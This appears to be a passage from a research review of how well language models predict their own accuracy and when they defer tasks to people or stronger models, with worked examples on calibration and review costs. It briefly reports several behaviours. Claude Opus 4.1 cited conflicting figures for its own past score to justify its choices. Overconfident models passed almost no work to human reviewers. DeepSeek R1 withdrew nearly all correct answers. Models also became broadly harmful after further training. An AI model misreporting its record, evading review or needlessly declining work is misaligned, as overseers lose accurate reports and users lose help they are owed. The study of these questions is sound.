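Blandfort and Pawar found no clear evidence that stronger models predict their own behaviour better. They compared the three frontier models with the smaller ones on the four evaluations where both groups varied enough. The correlation between self-reports and behaviour was only 0.02 higher for the frontier models, but the 95% interval ran from −0.12 to 0.17, so a useful improvement is possible. When the models were given the exact items, the correlations were 0.36 for the frontier models and 0.32 for the smaller ones. The frontier models' forecasts also fitted the smaller models' behaviour about as well as their own, so any advantage seems to come from better knowledge of AI systems in general.

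Across the twelve models, those with higher exam accuracy tended to give better self-reports, with a correlation of 0.48, though a trend this strong could arise by chance about one time in eight. Testing more models might confirm the trend. The data date from June to August 2026, and the developers have since released more capable models.

Blandfort and Pawar finetuned four models, each on records of its own behaviour, to see whether self-knowledge could be taught. Each training example contained a few yes-or-no questions of one kind and a prompt to predict how many of 100 such questions the model would answer with yes. The correct answer was the model's own measured rate. They then tested whether the models could predict their bias toward answering yes in 40 new categories of question.

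All four models improved, but the training also changed how they answered the questions. Qwen2.5-72B's bias moved by an average of 12 points. Its new forecasts correlated at 0.95 with its old behaviour and 0.85 with its new behaviour, so they partly described the model as it was before training. Gemma 4 changed by only 5 points, and its forecasts fitted both versions almost equally well. Llama 3.3 changed the most, by 27 points. The study's text says that Llama's forecasts also partly described its old behaviour, but the table shows a better fit with its new behaviour (0.93) than with its old (0.74).

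This problem may depend on how heavy the training is. Zeng and colleagues also trained models on records made before training began, and updating the records during training didn't change the results significantly. Nobody can know in advance whether the problem will arise, so researchers have to compare a trained model's forecasts with fresh measurements of its behaviour.

The gains also didn't carry over to other kinds of forecast. After the same kind of training as in the earlier two-model test, Llama 3.3 predicted features of its next answer correctly 74% of the time, up from 46%, but the correlation for its self-reports about rates only rose from 0.18 to 0.19. Blandfort and Pawar suggest that a model's next answer is already partly represented in its activations when it reads the prompt, so training only has to teach it to report what is there. A rate over many situations may not be represented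 anywhere at any one moment. That would favour forecasting the error rate over a month of tickets by asking about each ticket separately and averaging the answers. This explanation is a hypothesis, which the researchers did not test by looking inside the models.

### Limits of the comparison

The correlations don't measure whether the overall level of a forecast is right. The support team needs that level for its staffing, and it was often badly wrong in the domain profiles. On exam accuracy, self-reports based on the subjects' names averaged 8 points too low, and forecasts based on the exact questions averaged 7 points too high. These results are much better than a correlation of 0.06 might suggest.

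Models may also be able to report a large change in their overall behaviour even if they can't predict how their behaviour varies between situations. *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment* (2026) studied models that had become broadly harmful after further training. The models described themselves as more harmful without seeing any examples of their behaviour, and these descriptions shifted back after the researchers retrained them to behave well. This is compatible with Blandfort and Pawar's low correlations, which were calculated across situations within one model and so don't reflect a change that affects every situation equally.

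Agent tasks are a harder test of self-prediction than the other tasks. Even in the version with exact items, the model saw only the opening state of a task, while its behaviour depended on everything that happened afterwards. The published correlations average about 0.14 for the four agent evaluations and 0.31 for the other five. Some of that difference may arise because long interactions are hard to foresee, even for a forecaster with excellent self-knowledge.

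How well the outside baseline works depends on which models are in the pool. Other models' behaviour had an average correlation of 0.71 with that of DeepSeek V4 Pro with reasoning, but only 0.40 with that of Claude Sonnet 5 with reasoning. For breaking the airline's rules, the average correlation over all models was −0.09. The baseline would be less useful to a team whose model is unusual or whose work brings out differences between models. The pool also contains each frontier model at two reasoning settings, and the results at one setting could make the other look more predictable. That can't explain much of the overall result, because the baseline did just as well for the smaller models, which appear only once.

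Self-assessment looked more useful in another study that accounted for general difficulty. In *Beyond Confidence*, Bhattacharyya, Khanna and colleagues (2026) had 12 models answer questions from 38 tasks and then rate their confidence, their ability and the effort required. Claude Opus 4.7, which was not one of the 12, rated how hard each question would be for a typical language model. On the standard tasks, the models' own ratings generally helped to predict which answers were correct even after the researchers accounted for Claude's ratings. On the hard tasks, confidence ratings still helped for only six of the 12 models, although ability ratings helped for most of them.

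These models had already produced an answer when they rated themselves, while Claude saw only the question. An answer can contain signs of an error, such as a contradiction, that any reader could notice. The extra information could therefore have come from the answer rather than from privileged access. Showing Claude the answers too would help distinguish between these explanations.

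## Training a model to predict its own accuracy

When Blandfort and Pawar finetuned models on records of the models' own behaviour, the training also changed that behaviour. In earlier work on predicting accuracy, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) trained models to estimate P(IK), the probability that "I know". This is a model's chance of answering a question correctly, estimated before it produces any answer.

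They first had each model answer every trivia question 30 times, with enough randomness that its answers could differ. If 20 of the 30 answers were right, the question went into the training data 20 times with the label "I know" and 10 times with the label "I don't know". An extra output on the network then learned to predict the label. For this question, the training penalises an estimate q by

penalty = −20 ln q − 10 ln(1 − q)

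The penalty is smallest when q is 20/30. No label contains the figure 67%, but it is the estimate that the training rewards.

The table shows results for the largest model (52 billion parameters) after training on trivia alone and after training on the first four tasks in the list. A question counts as known if more than half of the model's answers to it were right.

| Task | AUROC, trivia only | AUROC, four tasks | Brier score, trivia only | Brier score, four tasks |
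|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 0.86 | 0.87 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| Arithmetic | 0.93 | 0.99 | 0.19 | 0.04 |
| Completing a story | 0.61 | 0.85 | 0.43 | 0.11 |
| Python functions | 0.69 | 0.88 | 0.16 | 0.11 |
| School word problems | 0.62 | 0.75 | 0.20 | 0.12 |

After training on trivia alone, the model ranked arithmetic questions even more accurately than trivia questions. Its Brier score on arithmetic was still much worse than after training on arithmetic, mainly because its probabilities were too high or too low overall. On story completion, it gave low estimates for nearly every story, although it could complete many of them. Its Brier score there was far worse than that of a constant 50% forecast.

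Most estimates on unfamiliar tasks were too low. Training on four tasks instead of one improved calibration on the word problems, but the remaining errors were mostly overestimates. A trained model's estimates may therefore be too low on one new task and too high on another, so a team can't correct them with a fixed adjustment.

The estimates responded sensibly to information in the prompt. For a question about which state's rodeo hall of fame was established in 2013, P(IK) was 18%. It rose to 78% when a Wikipedia article about the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame preceded the question, although the training had included no such articles. Correct hints for the word problems also raised the estimates, and even incorrect hints raised them somewhat, though by less.

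P(IK) might reflect only how hard a question is for any model. To check, Kadavath and colleagues trained two models of equal size that had learned from different text. On trivia questions that only one of the two could answer, each model gave higher estimates to the questions it could answer itself, by about 6 points on average. They also trained each model to predict the other's successes, so the calculation used earlier for *Looking Inward* applies here too, with AUROCs in place of accuracies:

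self-prediction bonus = ½ × [(0.863 + 0.872) − (0.846 + 0.863)] ≈ 0.013

There was some private information, but another model with the same record of right and wrong answers could predict almost as well.

### A direction in the activations

Kadavath and colleagues retrained the whole network, so their results don't show whether a model already contains a signal of its coming success. Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025), in *No Answer Needed*, looked for one in six open models without changing them. They recorded the activations in one layer when a model had just read a question and had not yet written anything. Then they let it answer, sorted the questions into successes and failures, and averaged the activations in each group. The direction they wanted is the difference between the two averages:

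w = average for successes − average for failures

A new question with activations h gets the score

score = (h − m) · w ÷ |w|

where m is the midpoint between the averages. The score measures how far the question lies toward the typical success. Suppose a layer had only two activations, averaging (3, 1) for successes and (1, 1) for failures. Then w is (2, 0) and m is (2, 1), and a question with activations (2.5, 4) scores 0.5. Its second activation is unusual but has no effect, because successes and failures don't differ on it. Real layers have thousands of activations, yet 160 graded questions were enough for a fairly good direction.

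The researchers fitted each direction on trivia and tested it on other subjects. They compared it with the model's stated confidence and with an outside predictor trained on the same graded trivia but using only the question text. The table gives AUROCs averaged over the six models.

| Test questions | Direction | Question text only | Stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 0.78 | 0.81 | 0.57 |
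| Birth years of notable people | 0.75 | 0.66 | 0.58 |
| Countries of cities | 0.84 | 0.68 | 0.63 |
| Olympic gold medals | 0.66 | 0.61 | 0.55 |
| Arithmetic | 0.83 | 0.44 | 0.61 |
| School word problems | 0.56 | 0.57 | 0.54 |

On trivia, the outside predictor did slightly better than the direction in the models' own activations. On the new subjects, the outside predictor lost most of its advantage over guessing, while the direction usually still predicted success well. The models therefore contained a signal of success that transferred to new facts and that their stated confidence mostly didn't reflect. Exceptions included Llama 3.3 70B, whose stated confidence on arithmetic had an AUROC of 0.91, compared with 0.84 for the direction.

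Part of this signal may be the fame of the person or thing in the question. Among the birth-year questions Mistral 7B answered correctly, those about Charles Darwin and Albert Einstein got the highest scores. Another language model's activations would also reflect Einstein's fame. The study didn't test whether another model's activations would work as well, so its results are compatible with the small advantage that *Masked by Consensus* found for a model's own activations on factual questions.

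The direction failed on word problems, where its AUROCs ranged from 0.50 to 0.60, but it did better on arithmetic questions such as "What is 531 times 955?", where they ranged from 0.78 to 0.86. The prompt examples for word problems showed final answers without working, and the models got between 11% and 44% of the problems right. More trivia examples didn't help. Choosing a different layer with hindsight raised the AUROC for Llama 3.3 70B from 0.50 to 0.63, so part of the failure came from using the layer that works best for trivia.

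The cut-off between expected successes and expected failures often didn't transfer, even where the ranking did. Ministral 8B had an AUROC of 0.84 on the city questions, but the cut-off that worked best on trivia sorted them into successes and failures with an accuracy of 50%, no better than chance. A direction and cut-off fitted to city questions reached 77%. The trivia cut-off had probably put nearly all the city questions on the same side. Counting the questions above such a cut-off would give a useless forecast of the total number of successes.

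### Accuracy nearby, consistency further away

Yax and colleagues (2026) examined what a model learns when trained to predict its own accuracy. They used ten small open models and five sets of multiple-choice questions. Two sets contained the same science and humanities questions from MMLU-Pro, one with four options and the other with ten. Another two contained arithmetic questions, again with four and ten options, and the fifth contained medical questions with four options.

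Each topic appeared in either training or testing, but not both. For example, models trained on biology and law were tested on history, philosophy and computer science. In arithmetic, the test topic was easy multiplication, while training included harder multiplication and every level of addition and subtraction. The arithmetic test was therefore much closer to its training data than the other tests were to theirs.

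The models answered without reasoning, and the researchers recorded the probability that each model gave to every option. A model's accuracy on a question is the probability it gave to the correct option, so the researchers could measure how often it would answer correctly without asking the question repeatedly.

Before training, the researchers asked each model to state its chance of being right as a percentage. On the test topics, the correlation between these estimates and the true accuracies averaged 0.04. After training, they read the estimates from a probe on the network's activations instead, and the average correlation was 0.73. Some of the improvement may come from this change in method, since Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues had found useful information in the activations of models that had no such training.

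The finetuned network could no longer answer questions, so it served only as a forecaster for the original model. Training it therefore couldn't change the answers it had to predict, which avoids the problem Blandfort and Pawar had.

Besides accuracy, Yax and colleagues calculated output consistency, which measures how strongly a model favours some options over others. If a question has M options and the model gives option j a probability of pⱼ, then

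output consistency = 1 − H ÷ ln M, where H = −Σ pⱼ ln pⱼ

H is the entropy of the answers, a measure of how spread out they are. Consistency is 0 if every option is equally likely and 1 if the model always picks the same one. Suppose a model chooses the same wrong option 95% of the time on a four-option question, and the other three options share the remaining 5% equally:

H = −0.95 ln 0.95 − 3 × 0.0167 ln 0.0167 ≈ 0.25

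output consistency ≈ 1 − 0.25 ÷ 1.39 ≈ 0.82

| Behaviour on a four-option question | Accuracy | Output consistency |
|---|---|---|
| Picks the right option 95% of the time | 95% | 0.82 |
| Picks the same wrong option 95% of the time | 1.7% | 0.82 |
| Picks at random | 25% | 0 |

The formula doesn't mention the correct answer, so a firm mistake and firm knowledge look the same.

On unfamiliar topics, the trained estimates correlated more strongly with consistency than with accuracy. For Qwen3.5-9B on medical questions, the correlation was 0.94 with consistency and 0.81 with accuracy. The model gave high estimates for many questions on which it reliably chose a wrong option. Its estimates also never fell below 25%, the accuracy of random guessing, although its true accuracy on many questions was lower. On arithmetic, where the test questions resembled the training questions, the same model's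 estimates correlated at 0.99 with accuracy and 0.84 with consistency.

Most of the other models showed the same pattern. When models trained on arithmetic were tested on medical or MMLU-Pro questions, their estimates also switched to following consistency. Yax and colleagues then looked at individual questions, measuring how similar each test question's text was to the 100 most similar training questions. Estimates for questions further from the training data were closer to consistency and further from accuracy. The correlation was 0.49, so distance accounts for about a quarter of the variation. It is unclear what determines the rest.

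Models also learned to track how consistent their answers were early in training, and learned their accuracy on particular training questions later. On the medical and MMLU-Pro sets, what they learned about accuracy didn't extend to the test topics. Yax and colleagues compare accuracy tracking to what an outside observer could learn by watching the model perform. On this view, training on graded answers teaches a model to recall its past accuracy well and gives it a more general ability to judge how settled its answer is.

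To test whether the probe had only picked up the option probabilities that a network computes in its last layers, the researchers repeated the training with the probe halfway through the network. The average correlation with accuracy fell from 0.73 to 0.55. The estimates still followed consistency but mostly stopped tracking accuracy on arithmetic.

### What this does to an error-rate forecast

Suppose the support team trains its model on graded tickets about an old product, and the model learns how often its answers are right at each level of consistency. On a new product, its estimates depend only on consistency. The miss in its forecast is then

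forecast accuracy − true accuracy = Σ share(s) × [old accuracy(s) − new accuracy(s)]

where share(s) is the share of new tickets with consistency s, and the bracket compares how accurate answers with that consistency were on the old product and are on the new one.

On the old product, the model was right on 90% of the tickets where its answers were consistent and on 50% of those where they varied. The new product has 1,000 tickets, and the model's answers are consistent on 800 of them. But only 65% of the consistent answers are right, because the model has learned some outdated instructions and repeats them each time.

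| Answers on the new product | Tickets | Forecast errors | Actual errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consistent | 800 | 80 | 280 |
| Varying | 200 | 100 | 100 |
| Total | 1,000 | 180 | 380 |

The model forecasts an error rate of 18%, but the true rate is 38%. It also ranks its answers less accurately. With the same mix of consistent and varying answers, its AUROC would have been 0.72 on the old product, but it is 0.55 on the new one. If the team starts with the 200 tickets that have the lowest estimates, it will find 100 errors and leave 280 among the answers that look safest. Asking the model the same questions again won't expose those 280, because it will mostly repeat its mistakes.

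A new subject doesn't always cause this problem. If the model is unsure about the new product and its answers vary, its accuracy estimates will fall, as they should. If its consistent answers are more reliable than before, it will forecast too many errors. It will forecast too few when consistent wrong answers are more common than they were in the training data.

The experiment by Yax and colleagues doesn't show how large this bias is in practice. They measured correlations, which aren't affected by the overall level of a forecast. They also chose the training and test topics so that each model would have nearly the same accuracy on both, with average differences of 0.7 to 4.4 points. Using a model's training accuracy as the forecast for every test question would therefore have predicted its total score well. Their questions needed no reasoning, and a model that works through a problem may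 discover some of its firmly held mistakes.

### Carrying confidence training to other questions

In *Generalization of Fine-Tuned Uncertainty Communication and Metacognition in Large Language Models*, Steyvers, Belem and Smyth (2025) used the conversion from consistency to accuracy to set the training targets. They had a model answer each question ten times and recorded how often it gave its most common answer. The target confidence was how often the most common answer was right across all questions with the same consistency, plus or minus a small random amount. For example, if the model gave the same answer eight times out of ten, and such answers were right 35% of the time, the target was about 35%.

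They trained GPT-4.1-mini and Llama 3.1 70B to state these confidences along with their answers. The models stated their confidence in words both before and after training, so a change in how they expressed it can't explain the improvement. The table shows the results for GPT-4.1-mini after training on the first three sets together.

| Test questions | AUROC before | AUROC after | ECE before | ECE after |
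|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 0.52 | 0.67 | 0.61 | 0.04 |
| School word problems | 0.53 | 0.77 | 0.75 | 0.06 |
| Trivia | 0.75 | 0.86 | 0.42 | 0.08 |
| Common misconceptions (new) | 0.67 | 0.73 | 0.10 | 0.18 |
| Medicine (new) | 0.71 | 0.75 | 0.23 | 0.18 |
| Law (new) | 0.58 | 0.63 | 0.33 | 0.20 |

The calibration errors before training are so large partly because of how the researchers chose the questions. They discarded many questions on which the model always gave the same answer, which left a harder set than the model would normally be given. Training would probably improve calibration less on an ordinary mix of word problems.

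Both kinds of improvement were smaller on new subjects, and calibration on the misconception questions got worse. These questions pair a true statement with a popular false belief. The model may have learned the false belief firmly from its training text, which would make it overconfident, as in the example of the new product. Training on unusually hard questions could also have made the model underconfident on easier ones. The calibration error counts both overconfidence and underconfidence, so it can't distinguish between these explanations.

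The researchers also trained the model to report its raw consistency, without converting it to accuracy. On the familiar subjects, the AUROC was about the same, but the calibration error was 0.27 higher. The ranking of the answers therefore came from consistency, while the graded answers set the predictions at the right overall level, which can change with a new subject.

Training a model to judge its accuracy in one format didn't reliably help when it was asked in another. Besides stating its confidence, the model was shown two questions and chose the one it was more likely to answer correctly. Training on these comparisons didn't improve the AUROC of its stated confidence on new subjects, and training on stated confidence didn't improve its overall ability to pick the question it would get right. If both responses came from a single internal estimate, improving that estimate should have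 helped with both tasks.

Training on both tasks together worked better for GPT-4.1-mini. Its AUROC for stated confidence reached 0.79 on medicine and 0.66 on law, and its comparisons improved too. Llama's stated confidence also improved, but its comparisons were worse than after training on comparisons alone. Steyvers and colleagues didn't ask either model for a total or a domain profile. Training carried over poorly even between these two similar tasks, so a team that wants a total should either train the model to forecast totals or average its confidence over the tickets.

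### Estimates before and after reasoning

A reasoning model can give one estimate when it reads a problem and another when it has worked out an answer. Finlay, Kurien and colleagues (2026), in *CALIBER*, trained models of 7 and 30 billion parameters to give both. The target for the early estimate was the share of several attempts at the problem that succeeded, much as for P(IK). The target for the late estimate was 1 if that particular answer was right and 0 if it was wrong. An estimate p with target t earned a reward of

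reward = 1 − (p − t)²

The training data were 30,000 mathematics problems with numerical answers. On other problems of the same kind, the late estimates had a calibration error of 0.03 for the smaller model and 0.02 for the larger one. These figures may be slightly too low, because the researchers used the same test problems to choose which saved version of each model to report.

On SimpleQA, where both models got only about 5% of the questions right, training reduced the calibration error from 0.72 to 0.30 for the smaller model and from 0.89 to 0.40 for the larger one. Almost all of the remaining error must be overestimation, since a model with 5% accuracy has very little room to underestimate itself. Allowing for that small amount of underestimation, average confidence was between 25% and 35% for the smaller model and between 35% and 45% for the larger one. A forecast based on the smaller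 model's estimates would have put its error rate at 65–75%, but the actual rate was about 95%.

Early estimates were harder to train. For comparison, the researchers trained the same two models with a simplified version of CoCA, an earlier method that uses only an estimate made before reasoning. On the mathematics problems, the larger model's calibration error was 0.02, but its AUROC was 0.51. It got 83% of the problems right, and a constant forecast of 83% would have had a Brier score of

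0.83 × 0.17 ≈ 0.14

which is also what the model scored. Like Forecaster A, it had learned its average and little else. The smaller model did better, with an AUROC of 0.68.

The training method probably causes this collapse. It compares several attempts at the same problem and reinforces those that earned more reward than the others. Every attempt at a problem has the same target for the early estimate, so if the model also gives nearly the same estimate each time, the rewards barely differ and the model has little to learn from. Finlay and colleagues saw early estimates collapse to a handful of values when they trained everything at once, so they trained the early estimate alone for the first 100 or 400 steps.

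The average confidence that the larger CoCA model learned didn't match its accuracy on other questions. On SimpleQA, its average confidence was still between 70% and 81%, but it got only 5% of the questions right.

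## Handing tasks to a stronger model or a person

An estimate of success is useful to a team mainly if it changes what happens to a task. The team can accept the model's answer or defer, which means passing the task to a person or a stronger model. Deferring also has drawbacks, so the team needs a rule for when it is worthwhile.

### When a review is worth its cost

Suppose an uncaught error costs a company 100, a review costs 40, and the reviewer is always right. If the model's answer has a probability p of being right, letting it stand costs (1 − p) × 100 on average. A review is therefore worthwhile when

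(1 − p) × cost of an error > cost of a review

or, with these costs, when p is below 1 − 40/100 = 60%. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026), in *Act or Escalate?*, prove that no other cut-off has a lower expected cost if the estimates are calibrated. The cut-off for accepting a contract in the coding experiments came from the same kind of reasoning.

GPT-5.2 Codex forecast an average 73% chance of success for its finished software repairs, but only 35% succeeded. If an error costs a company 100 and a review costs 40, leaving one of these repairs unchecked costs 65 on average, so reviewing it would be cheaper. But the company skips the review because the expected cost based on the forecast is only 27. Over 100 such repairs, it would pay 6,500 for errors when it could have paid 4,000 for reviews. Overestimating by 38 points has the same effect as lowering the cut-off for skipping review from 60%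 to 22%. Underestimation also wastes money, because it sends people work that the model would have got right.

An overconfident model can pass almost nothing to human reviewers. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), an AI system passed parts of a question to people when its confidence was below 80%. On one reading test, it passed on only about one part for every 20 questions.

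Reviewers also make mistakes. If a reviewer is right with probability a, and the reviewer's errors cost as much as the model's, a review is worthwhile when

a − p > cost of a review ÷ cost of an error

With the same costs, a review is worth paying for only if the reviewer is over 40 percentage points more likely to be right than the model. If the model has a 35% chance of success, the reviewer has to be right more than 75% of the time. If reviews were free, the task should go to whoever is more likely to be right, which is the version of the rule in *Human-AI Teaming Through the Lens of Calibration* (2026).

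Handing a small model's least confident answers to a larger model can lower accuracy. *Calibrated Evidence Inference With a Small, Permissively Licensed Open Model* (2026) tested this with small specialised models and a larger general one. For one of the small models, deferring 10% of the answers lowered accuracy from 94.1% to 92.9%.

### Letting the model apply the rule

A company could also leave the decision to the model. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju had eight models predict outcomes such as whether a hotel guest would cancel, then either act on the prediction or hand the case to a person. The prompt stated how accurate a simple statistical method was in similar cases. The researchers used the models' choices to calculate the accuracy at which each model would hand over half its cases. This was 53% for GPT-5-mini and 91% for the smaller GPT-5-nano. For two other models it was above 100%, meaning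 that they would hand over most cases even if the prediction were certain to be right.

When an error costs four times as much as a review, a model should send a task for review if its chance of being right is below 75%. Qwen3.5-9B made the right choice under this rule in 62% of cases. Telling it the costs or letting it reason at length hardly helped alone, but doing both raised the figure to 79%. The same combination raised GPT-5-mini's figure from 65% to 87%.

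DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju then finetuned Qwen3.5-9B to work through the rule step by step. It became almost perfect, even on a kind of decision not included in the training, as long as the prompt stated the accuracy. Without that figure, the model made one up, usually between 75% and 85%, and at the four-to-one cost ratio it chose correctly only 48% to 68% of the time. The training taught it the arithmetic, which one line of code could do, but not how often it would be right.

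### How many reviewers, and which tickets

The support team can use a forecast for the whole set to decide how many reviewers to schedule. Suppose each reviewer can check 20 tickets a day. Forecaster B predicted 180 errors in the 1,000 tickets, which is a day's work for nine people. The model made 400 errors, which would take 20 people a day to check even if they opened only the tickets with errors. The table shows what different policies would cost at 40 per review and 100 per missed error.

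| Policy | Tickets reviewed | Errors missed | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apply the 60% cut-off to B's estimates | 0 | 400 | 40,000 |
| Review 400 tickets at random | 400 | 240 | 40,000 |
| Review the 180 tickets B rates lowest | 180 | 220 | 29,200 |
| Review the 400 tickets B rates lowest | 400 | 0 | 16,000 |
| Review everything | 1,000 | 0 | 40,000 |

B rates every ticket at 70% or 90%, so none falls below the cut-off for review. With the correct total, the team would review the 400 lowest-rated tickets and save 24,000. Without B's ranking, the correct total would save nothing, because reviewing 400 tickets at random costs as much as reviewing none. The ranking also affects how many reviewers the team needs. To find nine-tenths of the errors, the team has to check 360 tickets if it uses B's ranking and about 900 if it chooses at random.

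If reviewers can check only a few answers, even a perfect ranking leaves many errors unreviewed. *Risk Is Not Review Value* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes a test with 720 answers, half of them wrong, and a limit of 144 reviews. Random selection left 80% of the wrong answers unreviewed. Ranking by risk left about 60%, which is the minimum, because 144 reviews can cover at most 144 of the 360 errors.

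It still mattered which wrong answers were sent for review. A reviewer can correct a wrong figure by checking the table it came from, but an overstated claim may have no obvious correction. Ranking by risk alone put about 43 fixable errors among the 144 reviews, and also considering the likely type of error raised this to about 102. The researchers planted the errors and decided which kinds were fixable, so the gain might be smaller with real errors and human reviewers.

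*System Switch* (2026) found that deferral helped more when a model's confidence better distinguished its correct decisions from its wrong ones. Five fast models passed their least confident decisions to a slower reasoning model. Compared with passing on decisions at random, this raised accuracy by 15 points for a model with an AUROC of 0.89 and 5 points for one with 0.77, but gave no advantage for the two models with AUROCs of about 0.60. The coding agents' estimates before and after hard repairs had AUROCs between 0.51 and 0.64, so they might be of little use for choosing which repairs to review, although five models on one test are too few to establish a minimum useful AUROC.

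### Predicting a judge's grade

Small models are cheap to run, and they would be more useful if they could identify which questions to pass to a larger model. In *RPRA*, Ashley, Le Lan and colleagues (2026) asked 11 models to predict, before answering a question, what grade their answer would get. Another language model, Llama 3.3 70B, graded the answers as great, ok or bad. The questions came from five collections covering medicine, general facts, competition mathematics, scientific programming and university-level exams.

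Given only the question, the smaller models typically predicted their grades no better than random guessing. The researchers then tried adding a report card to the prompt, listing the model's most common grade on each collection. They also tried finetuning on the judge's past grades, which makes the report card unnecessary. The table shows how much each method changed the share of correct predictions, averaged over the five collections.

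| Model | Report card | Finetuning |
|---|---|---|
| MobileLLM 0.9B | −10 points | −2 points |
| Llama 3.2 1B | +55 points | +52 points |
| Llama 3.2 3B | +7 points | +24 points |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0 points | +7 points |

Most of the benefit went to one model, Llama 3.2 1B. On competition mathematics, the report card raised the accuracy of its predictions by 91 percentage points, so at most 9% were right before and at least 91% afterwards. A model this small probably fails nearly all such problems, so it can predict its grade by recognising a competition problem and repeating the result on the card. A program that looked up the collection could do the same, and a fair test of self-knowledge would require the model to beat that program.

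The size of the gains is also uncertain because Ashley and colleagues measured plain prompting on three-quarters of the questions and the two kinds of help on the remaining quarter. The 2024 mathematics competition had 30 problems, so that quarter contained about eight. The researchers didn't test a complete system that passed questions to a larger model, so the savings are unknown.

Larger models could need the report card too. Llama 3.3 70B was both the judge and one of the models judged, and the report card improved its predictions of its own grades by 37 points.

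### The Delegate Game

Ackerman (2025), in *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs*, tested whether models would hand off the right questions, without asking them how confident they were. Language models have learned from huge amounts of human writing about inner experience, so they can produce a convincing self-report whether or not they have monitored themselves. Researchers who study animals can't ask for self-reports, so they let the animal skip a trial when it is unsure. Ackerman's Delegate Game is similar. The model sees how a teammate did on 50 earlier questions, then answers each new question or passes it to the teammate, aiming to maximize the team's score.

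Claude Opus 4.1's explanations of its choices illustrate the problem with self-reports. They gave its score on the earlier questions as 22%, 36% or 64%, depending on which figure supported the decision.

Ackerman had already given each model all the questions, so he knew which ones it could answer. He measured how strongly being able to answer a question correlated with choosing to answer it. A model could make good choices based only on how hard a question looks, so he controlled for the question's topic, its length, the type of answer and, where available, human ratings of difficulty. For some models, he also controlled for the model's own estimate of how many college-educated people would know the answer.

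That correlation was at most 0.3 for all 17 models on all four sets of questions, though newer models tended to do better. Part of the correlation may not reflect self-knowledge, because the controls didn't include how hard each question was for other language models.

A correlation of 0.3 would raise a team's score if the model used it well. Suppose the model and its teammate would each get half the questions right, independently of each other, and the model hands half of them to the teammate. The model would correctly answer 65% of the questions it keeps, the teammate would correctly answer 50% of the rest, and the team would score 57.5%. If the model handed over exactly the questions it would get wrong, the team would score 75%.

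In the real game, only Claude Sonnet 3.5 raised the team's score above what the better player would have got alone, by 5.4 points on science questions and 8.6 on short factual ones. In most other cases, the team did much worse than its better player. Some models, especially OpenAI's, hardly ever passed a question to their teammate, even one with a perfect record. Several models also passed questions with numerical answers more often, although they were better than average at those. An earlier interim report, *Do frontier LLMs know what they know*, found that Grok 3 and Gemini 2.0 Flash instead passed too many questions.

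### Asking about effort and ability

Asking models about their effort or ability may work better than asking about their confidence. When Bhattacharyya and colleagues had models rate themselves after answering, those ratings usually separated right answers from wrong ones better than confidence did. The best rating for each model had an average AUROC 7 to 10 points higher than confidence, though this somewhat overstates the advantage because the researchers identified the best rating from the same results. Effort was most informative on tasks that needed reasoning, while ability and confidence did better when the model had to recall a fact, possibly because recalling a wrong fact takes no more effort than recalling a right one.

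A team that wants to avoid paying for a failed attempt needs the rating before the model tries the task. In another experiment, researchers let six models abstain from hard questions and told them to reflect on their confidence, the effort required, their ability, or all three before deciding whether to answer. The table shows the accuracy of four models on the questions they answered.

| Model | Must answer | May abstain | Reflects on confidence | Reflects on effort | Reflects on all three |
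|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 28.2% | 32.2% | 35.2% | 39.4% | 41.5% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 38.2% | 44.4% | 45.7% | 46.9% | 53.4% |
| GPT-5.2 mini | 38.5% | 44.8% | 45.6% | 45.7% | 45.8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 52.4% | 52.5% | 52.8% | 53.0% | 53.2% |

Abstaining at random would leave these accuracies about the same, so Claude and DeepSeek must have partly predicted which questions they would fail. Gemini's ratings also became more informative when it reflected on effort and ability, but it didn't use them to decide when to abstain. A team could collect ratings like Gemini's and decide which questions to hand off.

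The researchers also scored the decisions to abstain with the F1 measure, which combines precision (the share of abstentions that avoided an error) with recall (the share of errors that the model avoided by abstaining). Claude's F1 rose from 0.32 to 0.59 when it reflected on effort. But Claude would have failed 72% of the questions, so abstaining from all of them would have scored even higher:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall) = 2 × 0.72 × 1 ÷ (0.72 + 1) ≈ 0.84

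### When declining looks like self-knowledge

In five of the six tests in *The Metacognitive Monitoring Battery* (Cacioli, 2026), 20 models answered questions and then chose whether to keep or withdraw each answer. DeepSeek R1 withdrew 91% to 99% of its answers, although it got every question right in four of these five tests.

In the sixth test, models chose whether to answer alone, take a hint or decline before answering each question. A right answer earned full credit, a right answer with a hint earned half, and declining earned a quarter, so declining made sense only when the chance of success was below 25%. DeepSeek R1 declined 98.6% of the questions and earned 25% of the available credit, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 earned 91%.

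A model that withdraws nearly everything will withdraw nearly all its errors, which can look like excellent self-monitoring. Cacioli guards against this by subtracting the withdrawal rate for right answers:

withdraw delta = share of wrong answers withdrawn − share of right answers withdrawn

Suppose a model gets 80 of 100 answers right, and a person reviews every answer it withdraws. With the costs used earlier, three ways of withdrawing answers compare as follows.

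| Behaviour | Wrong answers withdrawn (of 20) | Right answers withdrawn (of 80) | Withdraw delta | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps everything | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2,000 |
| Withdraws 95% of everything | 19 | 76 | 0 | 3,900 |
| Withdraws selectively | 12 | 16 | 40 points | 1,920 |

The model that withdraws 95% of its answers catches 19 of its 20 errors, but it costs nearly twice as much as one that never withdraws an answer. The selective model saves only 80 compared with never withdrawing, because 43% of the 28 answers it withdraws are wrong, barely above the 40% at which a review breaks even.

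Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the highest average withdraw delta, 39 points, so the selective model in the table is about as good as any that Cacioli tested. Five models, four of them versions of Gemini, kept nearly every answer and had deltas close to zero.

Sonnet 4.6 answered 98.6% of the questions in the sixth test directly, without requesting help in advance. Cacioli takes this as a sign that monitoring an answer and planning ahead are separate abilities. But Sonnet earned 91% of the credit this way, so answering directly was usually the right choice and there was little opportunity to show foresight.

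Other models do seem to use outside help selectively. In *Search2Skill* (Ye, Lan and colleagues, 2026), four Qwen3 models could search the web when they lacked the knowledge to answer a science question. Their search rates were 27 to 36 percentage points higher on questions they got wrong than on those they got right.

### Sending whole subjects to a person

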